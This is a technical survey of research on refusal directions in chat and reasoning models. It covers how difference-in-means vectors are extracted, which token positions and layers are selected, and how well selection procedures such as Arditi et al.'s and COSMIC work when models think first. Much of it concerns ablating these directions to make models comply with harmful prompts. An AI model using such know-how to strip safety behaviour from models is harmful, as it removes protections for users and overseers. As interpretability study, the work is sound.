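In the last two rows, both groups share one factor, so it cancels in the difference. Using only harmful prompts gives a pure refusal vector even at the last user token, although the vector there is so short that noise might obscure it in practice. Using only refused prompts gives a pure harmfulness vector even at the end of the template. At either position, switching between these two contrast sets rotates the vector by 90 degrees.

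Arditi and colleagues probably used a contrast set close to the first row, because their chat models made few exceptions. Yamaguchi and colleagues used a refused/answered set, so their vectors could differ from Arditi and colleagues' even if both teams had read activations at the same token.

Some evidence supports the last row. Zhao and colleagues cite a finding by Siu and colleagues that a vector computed at the last template token from refused harmful and refused harmless prompts may not cause refusal effectively. The illustration predicts this if harmfulness at that position does little to cause refusal.

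Another of their results fits less well. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, then subtracted the mean activation for answered harmless requests from the mean for harmful requests that the models now answered. Since the models answered both groups, the subtraction should have cancelled any refusal signal. Yet adding the resulting vector still made models refuse harmless requests at high rates, which declined only slightly as the number of fine-tuning examples grew. Perhaps the fine-tuned models still computed a refusal signal at the end of the template, but the training stopped it from affecting the answer. If so, grouping prompts by whether a model refuses doesn't always group them by the refusal signal in its activations.

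### When topic enters the difference

Two groups of prompts usually differ in more than harmfulness and refusal. If we add a third term to the illustration, $c_i\,s(t)\,w$, where $s$ measures some feature of the topic, the difference in means gains the term $c_i(\bar{s}_1 - \bar{s}_2)\,w$. This term is zero only if the two groups have the same average $s$ or the activation at position $i$ does not encode that feature ($c_i = 0$).

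The direction seems to vary more with the category of harm at the last user token than at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different categories of harm at both positions. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity with the other categories' directions of 0.6 at the last user token and 0.89 at the end of the prompt.

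The choice of category also changed the effect of the intervention. In the reply-inversion test on harmful requests from that category, subtracting the category's own user-token direction made the model answer "No" every time. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so in only 32% of cases, and subtracting an average over all categories did so in 52%. A contrast set drawn mostly from one category of harm could therefore give a direction that works poorly on another.

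Topic can also affect a direction read at the end of the template, as Kazei found in Qwen3-1.7B with thinking switched off. In this study, a refusal meant the model saying it didn't know the answer to a factual question, not declining for safety reasons. Kazei compared final-layer activations at the last prompt token between 147 refusals and 402 wrong answers.

One direction was the difference in means between the two groups, and the other came from a linear probe trained to tell them apart. Their cosine similarity was 0.46, an angle of about 63 degrees. The directions were interpreted by checking which next tokens each would make more likely. The probe's ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", which is how most of the refusals began. The difference in means also ranked "as" first, but its high-scoring tokens included words such as "current", "currently" and "present".

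All 147 refusals were responses to questions about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, whereas many of the wrong answers concerned earlier events. Removing this mismatch by limiting the comparison to questions about later events made the two directions less alike, with a cosine similarity of 0.36, and made the words about time more prominent. Kazei concludes that the difference in means captures topical and temporal content. Some of those words might instead come from the refusals themselves, since the model typically explained that its knowledge stopped at a certain date.

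The probe and the difference in means give different directions because they treat variation within each group differently. The difference in means keeps the full gap between the two averages along every axis. The probe gives less weight to a gap along an axis on which individual prompts vary widely. Kazei describes the probe's direction as close to $\Sigma^{-1} r$, where $r$ is the difference in means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Suppose the two groups differ by 3 units along a topic axis with a variance of 9, and by 1 unit along a refusal axis with a variance of 0.25. The difference in means is (3, 1), which points mostly along the topic axis. Dividing each component by its variance gives (0.33, 4), which points almost entirely along the refusal axis.

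However, the probe direction was less effective for interventions than a direction Kazei had optimised in the same study to make the model open with a refusal phrase. When activations were pushed by 0.3 times their typical length, the probe direction produced such an opening on 35% of test questions, and the optimised direction did so on all of them. Topic information in a difference in means doesn't necessarily make it work badly either. In Qwen-1.8B, ivanc987 found that matching the topics of harmful and harmless prompts hardly changed the effect of ablation.

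### Models that think before answering

The three models that Zhao and colleagues studied do not write a chain of thought, which may be why refusal is strong at the end of the template. In a reasoning model, the illustration's $b_i$ could be small there and grow during the chain of thought, or it could already be large if the prompt mostly determines whether the model refuses.

The meaning of $q$ also changes. A given prompt produces the same activations at its end every time, even when the outcome depends on the chain of thought, so a direction read there can reflect only how likely the prompt is to end in refusal. Activations inside the chain of thought can also reflect whether a particular response is heading toward refusal, so contrasting refused and answered responses there could capture information that no position in the prompt contains.

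## How a position is selected, and what breaks when the model thinks first

Every position and layer gives its own difference-in-means vector, so researchers have to pick one. Arditi and colleagues intervened with each candidate and kept the one that best controlled refusal on a set of validation prompts. To save time, they judged each intervention by the first token of the model's response. In a chat model that token starts the answer, but in a reasoning model it usually starts the chain of thought, so most of the procedure no longer measures refusal.

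### The refusal metric

The surest way to find out whether a model refuses is to let it write a full response and read it. Repeating this for every candidate vector and every prompt takes a lot of computation, so Arditi and colleagues used a shortcut. For each model family, they listed the tokens that typically begin a refusal. Llama-3's list has just one token, "I" (from "I cannot"), and Qwen's has two, "I" (from "I'm sorry") and "As" (from "As an AI"). If $\mathcal{R}$ is this list and $p_t$ is the probability that the next token is $t$, the estimated probability of refusal is the sum over the list, and the refusal metric is its log-odds:

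$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p_t, \qquad \text{refusal metric} = \log\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

The metric is 0 when the next token has a 50% chance of being on the list. A 90% chance gives 2.2, and a 1% chance gives −4.6. Log-odds also spread out probabilities near 0 and 1. For example, 99% and 99.99% differ by less than one percentage point, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2.

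The researchers used the same metric to filter the instructions, dropping harmful ones that scored below 0, which the model would probably have answered, and harmless ones that scored above 0.

Later studies have reused this approach. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) applied it to prompts in 14 languages. For each language, the researchers chose as refusal tokens those that often began responses to harmful prompts but not responses to harmless ones.

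### Scoring the candidates

Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens, which makes 160 candidate vectors. The 2024 procedure puts each one through four checks:

1. Ablate the vector while the model processes the 32 harmful validation prompts, and average the refusal metric. This is the bypass score, and lower is better.
2. Add the vector while the model processes the 32 harmless validation prompts, and average the refusal metric again. This induce score must be above 0.
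3. Ablate the vector on the harmless prompts and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. This KL score must be below 0.1.
4. Reject the vector if it comes from the last fifth of the layers.

Among the candidates that pass, the one with the lowest bypass score wins.

The third check uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution $q$ is from another, $p$:

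$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

It is zero when the two are identical. A high value on harmless prompts means that the ablation is disturbing something besides refusal.

The layer limit excludes late layers, where the bypass score can be misleading. A vector from these layers may be only the model's signal for writing the word "I". Ablating it would stop the model from writing that word and give an excellent bypass score, even if the model went on to refuse in other words. In Llama-3 8B, the limit removes 30 of the 160 candidates.

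### Which positions won

The table gives the selected vector that Arditi and colleagues report for each of the 13 chat models. Layer numbers start at 0, and the scores are rounded.

| Winning position | Model | Layer | Bypass score | Induce score | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Qwen 1.8B | 15 of 24 | −4.4 | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| −1 | Qwen 7B | 17 of 32 | −5.4 | 1.1 | 0.07 |
| −1 | Qwen 14B | 23 of 40 | −5.1 | 1.6 | 0.01 |
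| −1 | Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | −4.2 | 1.9 | 0.03 |
| −1 | Yi 34B | 37 of 60 | −11.1 | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| −1 | Gemma 7B | 14 of 28 | −12.2 | 6.9 | 0.09 |
| −1 | Llama-2 7B | 14 of 32 | −5.3 | 5.9 | 0.07 |
| −1 | Llama-2 13B | 26 of 40 | −4.4 | 2.8 | 0.09 |
| −1 | Llama-2 70B | 21 of 80 | −4.6 | 5.2 | 0.04 |
| −2 | Gemma 2B | 10 of 18 | −14.4 | 6.7 | 0.07 |
| −5 | Yi 6B | 20 of 32 | −6.7 | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| −5 | Llama-3 8B | 12 of 32 | −9.7 | 7.7 | 0.06 |
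| −5 | Llama-3 70B | 25 of 80 | −7.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The selected position differs between the two Yi models and between the two Gemma models, even though each pair shares a chat template, so the template alone doesn't determine the position. The selected layer also varies a lot, from about a quarter of the way through the model in Llama-2 70B to more than three quarters in Qwen 72B.

Some of the selected vectors only just met the conditions. Llama-3 70B's induce score of 0.126 corresponds to a refusal probability of about 53%, whereas Llama-3 8B's corresponds to more than 99.9%. The vectors for Gemma 7B and Llama-2 13B had KL scores just under 0.1, and Qwen 72B's came from layer 62, when the cutoff was layer 64. Slightly different limits could have changed which vector was selected in these close cases. The limits are a matter of judgement, and Wang and colleagues, for example, allowed a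 KL score of up to 0.2.

The selected position may also be only slightly better than the next best. Siu and colleagues reran the 2024 procedure and compared it with COSMIC, their own selection method. In the two models that both studies cover, Llama-3 8B and Gemma 7B, the rerun reproduced the original position and layer exactly. The two methods selected layers at most one apart in all seven models where the 2024 procedure found a vector, but different positions in three of them. In Llama-3 8B, for instance, the 2024 procedure selected −5 and COSMIC selected −1. Wang and colleagues found that the same two positions worked best in the closely related Llama-3.1 8B. So several template tokens probably give a usable direction in many chat models, and the table shows which one was selected.

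### What fails when the next token opens a thought

The effects described here are inferences from the formulas, not experimental results.

Suppose a model writes the opening thinking token with near certainty after every prompt, leaving "I" and "As" with a combined probability of 0.01%. The refusal metric is then about −9.2 for both harmful and harmless prompts. The prompt filter would discard every harmful prompt, including those the model goes on to refuse, and keep every harmless one.

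If an experimenter turned the filter off, the ranking of candidates would depend on tiny changes in the probability of words that the model hardly ever writes at that point. The model would also seem to have stopped refusing before anyone intervened, because its starting score of −9.2 is already lower than the bypass scores that nine of the 13 chat models reached after ablation.

The induce score would mislead in the opposite way. Even if adding a vector made the model think and then refuse every harmless request, the score would stay far below 0 because the response would still begin with a thinking token. Most or all candidates would fail, and the experimenter might conclude that the model has no refusal direction. A vector could pass only by making the model skip its thinking and open with "I", so the procedure might favour vectors that disrupt the response format.

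The KL check would pass almost everything. If ablation lowered the probability of the opening thinking token from 99.9% to 99%, the divergence would be about 0.007, treating all other tokens as one. The probability would have to fall to about 90% before the divergence reached 0.1. The check measures only this first token, but errors could accumulate over the long chain of thought that follows. In the reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, ablation typically reduced scores on benign benchmarks by 5 to 30%, compared with less than 1% on average in the 2024 chat models.

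Some templates supply the opening thinking token, so the next token is the first word of the thought, which is hardly a better guide to whether the model will refuse. Yamaguchi and colleagues took five opening sentences that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had written for the same harmful prompt and had the model continue each one 15 times. The mean compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.00 for one opening to 0.98 for another, but all five began with "Okay, so", so the first word could not have predicted the difference. A metric that treats "I" as a sign of refusal could even count a thought that began "I need to work out" as a refusal.

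### Judging complete answers

The most direct remedy is to let the model finish thinking and judge its answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues did this with StrongREJECT, an evaluator that scores whether a response refuses and how specific and convincing it is. Its input is only the prompt and the final answer, not the chain of thought. They also used the scores to sort prompts into refused and answered groups for their contrast set, which avoids the next-token filter.

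The drawback is the amount of computation. Llama-3 8B has 130 candidates after the layer limit. For a reasoning model with as many, testing each one on 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts would take 8,320 complete responses. If each chain of thought ran to 1,000 tokens, the model would have to generate more than 8 million tokens. The original procedure needs only one pass over each prompt, and it took about an hour for the largest chat models. Averaging activations over several tokens reduces the computation because it leaves one candidate per layer.

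The judge also has to recognise refusals. Yang and colleagues labelled 50 responses to harmful instructions by hand and used them to compare phrase matching, which the 2024 study also used, with a Llama Guard safety classifier.

| Method | Refusals identified | Non-refusals identified | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 36% | 100% | 68% |
| Guard model | 84% | 88% | 86% |

Judging by the overall figures, half of the responses were refusals, so phrase matching caught 9 of the 25 refusals and the guard model caught 21. The sample is small and comes from a study of one reasoning model, but the gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

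Every missed refusal counts as compliance. Suppose a reasoning model refuses all of 100 harmful prompts before any intervention. With the accuracy in the table, phrase matching would count 64 of those refusals as compliance, and the guard model would count about 16. An experimenter who ablated a useless direction and scored only the ablated model with phrase matching could easily mistake the 64 for a partial success.

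Guard models classify answers by whether they are harmful, which is not quite the same as whether they are refusals. Arditi and colleagues print an example in which an ablated model corrects a false premise in the request, so its answer is neither a refusal nor harmful. A guard model would label this answer safe, just as it would a refusal. For this reason, they report both a phrase-based score and a guard-model score.

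### Measuring after the thought, or without one

An experimenter could also keep the next-token metric and apply it after the closing thinking token, where the answer starts. With stored chains of thought, this would take fairly little compute, because each candidate can be tested with one pass over existing text, without generating anything new.

The list of refusal tokens would need revising, though. If phrase matching caught only 36% of the refusals in the sample that Yang and colleagues labelled, at most 36% can have opened with one of the listed phrases. Wang and colleagues' method for finding refusal tokens in each language might also work here, if it skips any whitespace at the start of the answer.

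A more serious problem is that the model wrote the stored chains of thought without the intervention. When Yang and colleagues steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal, it complied with at most 39% of harmful prompts when its original chain was kept, and with up to 94% when it wrote a new one. Selecting directions with stored chains could therefore rule out a direction that works very well when the model writes a new chain.

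Switching thinking off is the simplest remedy where the model allows it. The next token is then the start of the answer again, and the 2024 procedure can run much as before if the experimenter accounts for the template's different ending. In Qwen3, the candidate vectors read at positions up to the newline after "assistant" are the same in both modes, and only their scores change.

But those scores measure the model when it isn't thinking. When Yang and colleagues removed the chain of thought, compliance reached 70%, well above the rate with the original chain and well below the rate with a new one. The model may also refuse different prompts when it doesn't think, which would affect the filter and any contrast set built from refusals. Running the procedure with thinking off seems a reasonable way to make a shortlist, but the final choice should depend on complete responses with thinking on.

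### Selecting by similarity of activations

COSMIC, the method from Siu and colleagues, compares activations instead of using refusal tokens. They point out that these tokens are unreliable even in chat models, since "I" also begins "I can do that" and a refusal can begin "Here's why I cannot help".

The method first finds the 10% of layers where activations for harmful and harmless prompts are least similar. At those layers, it takes the mean activation at the first output token in four conditions. These are harmless prompts without intervention ($\bar{a}$), harmless prompts with the candidate vector added ($\bar{a}_+$), harmful prompts without intervention ($\bar{b}$), and harmful prompts with the vector ablated ($\bar{b}_-$). A good refusal direction should make the model process harmless prompts like harmful ones when added, and the reverse when ablated. The score is therefore

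$$S = \cos(\bar{a}_+, \bar{b}) + \cos(\bar{a}, \bar{b}_-)$$

COSMIC selects the candidate with the highest score. It keeps the KL limit of 0.1 and the ban on the last fifth of the layers, and adds a filter on the layers allowed for position −1.

Siu and colleagues tested COSMIC when the first token doesn't indicate whether a prompt is harmful. They instructed six chat models to refuse every validation prompt, which makes selection by refusal tokens impossible. COSMIC still chose directions that worked about as well as its usual ones. When the researchers removed the instruction and ablated these directions, each model fulfilled a share of harmful prompts within two percentage points of its normal result. Adding the direction worked less well in Llama-3.1 70B, where the rate of induced refusals fell by 24 points to 46%.

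The method depended much more on the contrast set. The researchers also applied the instruction to the extraction prompts, so that the models refused both groups. The share of requests fulfilled after ablating the direction then fell from 89% to 17% in Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 63% to 84% in Llama-3.1 8B, so a contrast set with no difference in refusal doesn't always give a worse direction.

The first token is also uninformative in a reasoning model, though for a different reason, so COSMIC may be a better starting point there than the original metric. Ri and colleagues could predict refusal quite well from the activation at the first thinking token, which suggests that activations there contain information about refusal that COSMIC could use. But Siu and colleagues evaluated COSMIC on instruction-tuned chat models. In a reasoning model, it would select a direction based on the model's state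 as thinking begins, which may not determine the final answer, and its KL limit would still apply only to the first token.

The result for Gemma-2 27B suggests that a selection procedure can also choose a vector that does nothing. The 2024 procedure found no acceptable vector for this model. COSMIC chose one from position −4 at layer 0, but the model fulfilled 0% of harmful prompts with that vector ablated. If layer 0 means the input to the first layer, as it does in the 2024 study, the activations there are only token embeddings. Position −4 is a template token, so its embedding is the same for every prompt. The difference in means should therefore be zero, and intervening with it should have no effect.

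A vector that has no effect can still get a high similarity score if $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are nearly parallel to begin with, and Siu and colleagues report unusually high similarity between harmful and harmless activations in this model. This explanation is a guess, but it shows why similarity scores need to be checked against behaviour. Requiring an induce score above 0 can reject every candidate, whereas choosing the highest similarity always selects one unless the filters remove them all.

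How cleanly a direction separates the two groups is also an unreliable criterion. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* identifies directions in GPT-OSS-120B for harmfulness, refusal, and a mismatch between the prompt and the chain of thought. The refusal direction had the highest linear separability, but its causal effect was brittle.

### The best of many candidates

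Choosing the best of many candidates also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose an experimenter tests 160 useless vectors on 32 validation prompts, and each vector has a 5% chance of seeming to reverse the refusal on any given prompt. These false successes could occur because the judge makes mistakes, or because the model's responses vary from run to run, as they do in reasoning-model studies that sample responses at random.

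A useless vector scores 1.6 out of 32 on average. The probability that a particular one scores 5 or more is

$$P(X \ge 5) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{32}{k}\, 0.05^k \, 0.95^{32-k} \approx 0.020$$

Any one vector has a 2.0% chance of scoring 5 or more. If the 160 vectors are independent, the probability that at least one of them does is $1 - (1 - 0.020)^{160}$, or about 96%. The best score is 5 or 6 about 83% of the time, and the best vector then appears to work on 16 to 19% of prompts, although its true rate is 5%.

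The bias is usually smaller than this because real candidates are not independent, since vectors from neighbouring layers tend to be similar. If the 160 vectors behaved like 20 independent ones, the most common best score would be 4.

Testing the selected candidate on new prompts removes the bias. Arditi and colleagues did this, and many of their effects were also far larger than chance could produce. The bias is a greater risk in reasoning models, where effects are often weaker and complete responses take so much compute to generate that researchers may be tempted to use few prompts.

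The bias can also distort a comparison between positions. In a 32-layer model, taking candidates from five tokens at the end of the prompt gives 160 vectors, while averaging over the chain of thought gives 32. If all of these vectors are useless and independent, the best prompt-end vector will typically score 5 or 6 and the best chain-of-thought vector 4 or 5. The end of the prompt would look like the better place to read activations only because it supplied five times as many candidates.

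## Reading before the first thought: the end of the prompt and the opening thinking token

Ri and colleagues provide the main evidence on how much of a refusal is present before the chain of thought. Their probes predicted eventual refusals from what they call the first thinking token, which is not the opening thinking token. A probe that predicts refusal is also different from a refusal direction.

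### Predicting refusal from the first token

The study used Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model wrote one response to each of 2,500 harmful and 6,750 benign prompts. Ri and colleagues chose difficult sets, including 2,000 harmful prompts written as jailbreaks and many benign prompts that look harmful. Four safety classifiers labeled the final answers, and an answer counted as a refusal if at least three classifiers labeled it as one.

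For each model, the researchers took the final-layer activation at the first thinking token and reduced it to 100 principal components, the axes along which activations vary most. They trained a logistic regression probe on these components to predict the label. They used five-fold cross-validation, training each probe on four fifths of the prompts and using it to predict labels only for the remaining fifth.

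A small example shows what the two reported metrics, AUROC and balanced accuracy, mean. Suppose a probe gives three refused responses scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four answered ones scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 12 ways to pair a refused response with an answered one, and the refused response scores higher in 11 of them, so the AUROC is 11/12, or 0.92. Balanced accuracy also requires a cutoff for predicting refusal. With a cutoff of 0.35, the probe correctly classifies all three refusals and three of the four answers, so its balanced accuracy is the average of 100% and 75%, or 87.5%.

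Balanced accuracy is useful when one outcome is rare. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts, so a probe that always predicted compliance would have 86.9% accuracy on that set but only 50% balanced accuracy.

The real probes had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 and a balanced accuracy of 76.3% to 87.8%, so the "about 88%" in the paper's abstract is the best result, not a typical one. In the version listed by ICML, a machine-learning conference, Ri and colleagues report an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a balanced accuracy of about 90%. With harmful and benign prompts pooled, the AUROC ranged from 0.90 in Phi-4-Reasoning to 0.97 in Qwen3-8B. Since 0.97 is above the range of 0.84 to 0.95, that range presumably describes the harmful and benign sets separately. If so, the probes must have detected more than whether a prompt was harmful, because harmfulness doesn't vary within a set.

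### Which token is first

Ri and colleagues exclude the delimiter tokens from the chain of thought and call the first remaining token $r_1$. Qwen3-8B writes the opening thinking token right after the prompt, so $r_1$ comes at least one token later. Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning also use thinking tags. In GPT-OSS-20B, $r_1$ follows the label "analysis" and its markers. In the updated template of the DeepSeek distills, which the researchers used for some additional measurements, the prompt already contains the opening thinking token and a newline, so $r_1$ should be the first token the model generates.

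It is still unclear which token $r_1$ is. A newline often follows the opening thinking token, so $r_1$ could be that newline or the first word, depending on whether the parsing removes whitespace. The paper also describes the reading as coming before any visible thinking, but its notation places the activation at $r_1$, after the model has generated that token. The difference hardly matters if every chain of thought opens the same way, but it would matter to someone extracting a direction at the same position.

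The researchers trained probes at 20 evenly spaced positions in the prompt, excluding template tokens because these are the same for every prompt. The last position should therefore be at or near the last user token. So the study has readings from the user's message and from the start of the thought, but none from the role token or the opening thinking token between them.

### Whether the prompt text would do as well

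As a control, Ri and colleagues trained a classifier on the text of the first thinking token alone. Its pooled AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60, but its input didn't include the prompt. They report no classifier trained on the prompt text, so we can't tell from the study whether one would match the activation probes.

Prompt text can predict some refusals. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58.1% of the benign prompts from the benchmark OR-Bench, 42.9% of those from FalseReject and 3.0% of those from CoCoNot. The study's main benign set contains 1,319 prompts from OR-Bench, 1,187 from FalseReject and 379 from CoCoNot. A classifier that recognised only which benchmark a prompt came from would reach an AUROC of about 0.67 on this set. One that also learned which topics the model tends to refuse would probably do better, though how much better is unknown.

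The prompt and the first few generated tokens fully determine the activation, so in principle the text contains everything the probe could use. But the model may have computed something from that text that a simple text classifier would miss. Kazei reports a refusal signal beyond prompt features in Qwen3-1.7B, but for refusals due to missing knowledge and with thinking switched off. The same control for prompt features would be worth running on safety refusals with thinking switched on.

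### How much is settled by then

Ri and colleagues also compared each model with thinking on and off, sampling 32 responses per prompt in each mode. The majority outcome was the same in both modes for 70 to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and prompt set. High agreement is less informative when a model answers nearly everything, because its outcome will usually be the same in both modes anyway. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused only 6.0% of the benign prompts.

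Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that the outcome rarely changes after the first 20% of the chain of thought. This doesn't show that the prompt alone determines the outcome. In a 1,000-token chain, the model has already written 200 tokens by that point, and in some cases they found that the same prompt led to different outcomes when the chain opened differently.

How well the first token predicts refusal also depends on training. Fine-tuning the models on safety reasoning written by other models lowered the AUROC by 0.11 on average, but the AUROC stayed about the same when the training used the model's own reasoning. A token position that works well in one reasoning model may therefore work less well after that model is fine-tuned.

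### From prediction to a refusal direction

A trained probe can support the claim that refusal is predictable from the first thinking token. It does not show that a difference in means taken at that token points along the axis the probe uses, or that changing the activation along that axis changes the model's behaviour.

In the earlier example of topic and refusal axes, if the activations in each group are normally distributed, the best probe has an AUROC of 0.94. Projecting the same activations onto the difference in means gives only 0.78. So even where a probe scores in the range that Ri and colleagues report, the difference in means at the same token could be fairly poor.

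The study does contain one measurement of the difference in means, called the Fisher discriminant ratio:

$$J(t) = \frac{\lVert \mu_R(t) - \mu_C(t) \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\,\Sigma_W(t)}$$

Here $\mu_R$ and $\mu_C$ are the mean activations for refused and answered prompts at position $t$ in the chain of thought. The numerator is the squared length of their difference, and the denominator is the total variance within the groups. $J$ was high at the first token in all four models and in five others, so the difference in means is large there relative to the spread of individual activations. But $J$ measures only the size of the gap, so it doesn't show whether the gap comes mainly from refusal or from topic.

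The peak may also be partly due to the token itself. Most chains of thought open with much the same word, so word choice adds little to the variance at the first token. Later in the chain, the word at a given position varies between responses, which would raise the denominator even if the difference in means stayed the same. This is conjecture, but replacing the first word with a fixed one in every response would test it.

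Using the final layer limits how much the direction can affect behaviour. The model uses that layer's output only to pick the next token, so adding a vector there at a single position can affect the rest of the response only by changing that token. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers for a related reason. To find a direction with a more lasting effect, an experimenter would need to read the first token's activations again at a middle layer.

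### A drop in refusal at the first generated token

*First Token Matters* (September 2026) provides some evidence that the model's state at this point affects its behavior. Adding refusal vectors to the activations at only the first generated token reduced the rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts from StrongREJECT. The rate fell from 49.2% to 15.0% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 37.4% to 7.4% in the Llama-8B distill.

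But the researchers obtained these vectors from a related chat model, not by taking a difference in means at that token. They disabled 200 of the model's attention heads and averaged the resulting change in activations over the tokens of harmful prompts. Making the chain of thought open with the word "Safety" had a similar effect, lowering the rates to 20.1% and 4.5%. So the experiment shows that the start of the thought is an effective place to intervene, but not that it is a good place to extract a direction.

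The same paper reports that refusal "collapses" in the distills at the first generated token. On harmful prompts, activations from the distills and from related chat models had similar projections onto the refusal vectors while the models read the prompt, but the distills' projections dropped sharply at that token. The gap between distill and chat model widened by 189% of the average projection size in the Llama-8B pair, 100% in the Qwen-14B pair and 20% in the Qwen-7B pair.

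This is compatible with the successful predictions of Ri and colleagues, because the projection can drop for every prompt while refused and answered prompts remain just as far apart. In the AUROC example, subtracting 0.3 from all seven scores would leave the ranking unchanged, so the AUROC would still be 0.92. The Llama-8B distill shows both effects, since it is one of the five additional models in which Ri and colleagues found a high $J$ at the first token.

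Some of the drop in the projection may come from the models starting with different words. In the distills, "Okay" and "Alright" together had nearly all the probability for the first generated token, which implies that the template had already supplied the opening thinking token. The related chat models often began with "I". The comparison is therefore between activations at different words, whose embeddings don't cancel as they would at a shared template token. In the Llama-8B distill, the projection also dropped noticeably on harmless prompts, which a loss of refusal can't easily explain, though it stayed comparatively stable on them in the Qwen-7B distill.

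### The role token and the opening thinking token

In a template such as Qwen3's, the role token "assistant" and the opening thinking token are two places apart. Their embeddings cancel in the difference in means, but the activations at the two tokens may still carry different information. The role token appears in chat training whether or not the model thinks, so its activation could retain a refusal signal from ordinary chat training. The opening thinking token comes later and can draw on the role token, but its activation could also carry information about how to begin reasoning. These are conjectures, and testing them would require extracting directions at both tokens with the same contrast set.

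*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that turning thinking off shifted the first generated token's attention from the word "assistant" to the empty span between the thinking tags. Removing the attention heads involved in this shift reduced refusals more than removing random heads did. This is indirect evidence that the token that matters most for refusal may differ between modes, which is another reason not to assume that a position selected with thinking off will be the best with thinking on.

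Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that activations near the end of the prompt vary along few axes. The paper measured this with the participation ratio, which is 10 when activations vary equally along ten axes and not at all along the others. At the template token chosen as the decision site, the ratio was 12.8 in GPT-OSS-20B and between 8.6 and 14.7 in three chat models. At positions in ordinary text, it was above 33 in those chat models.

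This changes how to judge the similarity of two directions, because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, but those confined to about ten dimensions often aren't. In the three chat models, unrelated directions would exceed a cosine similarity of 0.41 to 0.51 only 5% of the time. A similarity of 0.4 between two directions read at such a token is therefore weak evidence that they represent the same thing.

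Reblitz-Richardson also found that the refusal direction lies along axes with very little variance, including in GPT-OSS-20B. The probes of Ri and colleagues used only the 100 axes with the most variance, so they might predict refusal from something correlated with that direction while missing the direction itself. This is only a possibility, because the two studies differ in layer, position and scaling. The first thinking token predicts most outcomes in GPT-OSS-20B, but according to Reblitz-Richardson, the model's chain of thought can lead it into or out of a refusal.

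### "The last token" in studies of Qwen3

*Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models*, a forum post, reads activations after the MLP at "the last token" of each prompt. It doesn't state whether the prompt included the chat template or whether thinking was on, so the last token could be the last user token, a newline or a blank line.

The author sorted 1,271 harmful prompts into 74 topics, generated harmless counterparts and computed differences in means by topic. This gave 12 directions with cosine similarities of around 0.3. Ablating a single direction did not remove refusal in Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, but ablating several reduced it. The author concludes that refusal occupies several dimensions in larger reasoning models.

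That may be right, but the low similarities could have other explanations. The topics average only about 17 harmful prompts each, so noise could make their directions look more different than they are. Zhao and colleagues also found that directions for different categories of harm were less alike at the last user token than at the end of the template. If the author read activations at the last user token, the 12 directions may partly represent topics. The post compares one direction with several at a single position, so it can't show whether one direction from a better position would have been enough.

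For Qwen3-14B, *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) selected layer 25 and the fourth token from the end of the prompt. In Qwen3's template, that token is the newline after the turn delimiter when thinking is on, but the opening thinking token when thinking is off. The description is therefore ambiguous without the rendered prompt.

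## Reading inside the chain of thought and at its end

Activations inside the chain of thought are worth reading only if the chain affects whether the model refuses. Yamaguchi and colleagues show that it does in their variance experiment, and their detailed results give the size of the effect.

### Whether the chain affects the outcome

Each prompt had up to 25 answers, five from each of five chains, each scored for compliance from 0 to 1. The researchers added 500 borderline prompts to their main set of 1,946 for this experiment because some models, especially GPT-OSS-20B, refused so much of the main set.

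The paper compares two standard deviations of the answers' scores. The first covers all the answers to a prompt, whichever chain they followed. The second covers only the answers from one chain, averaged over the prompt's chains. In the paper's example, a prompt has two chains. Every answer from the first chain scores 0 and every answer from the second scores 1, so the standard deviation within each chain is 0. Across all the answers, half of which score 0 and half 1, it is 0.5. The two differ because the outcome depends entirely on the chain. If both chains had led to the same mix of refusals and compliant answers, the two standard deviations would have been about equal.

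The table gives the averages over all prompts.

| Model | Mean compliance score | Standard deviation, all answers to a prompt | Standard deviation, answers from one chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain of thought reduced the spread in every model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome rarely varied, but when it did, the chain almost completely determined it.

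The averages exaggerate the effect somewhat, because each chain has only five answers. Suppose a model refuses a prompt in 24 of 25 answers and complies once by chance. The standard deviation of all 25 scores is 0.20. Four of the chains have a standard deviation of 0 and the fifth has 0.40, so the average within chains is 0.08, a drop of 59% even though the chain had no influence. For all-or-nothing scores, this is about the largest average drop that chance alone would produce. It is larger than the drop in the first three models, but far smaller than the 93% drop in GPT-OSS-20B.

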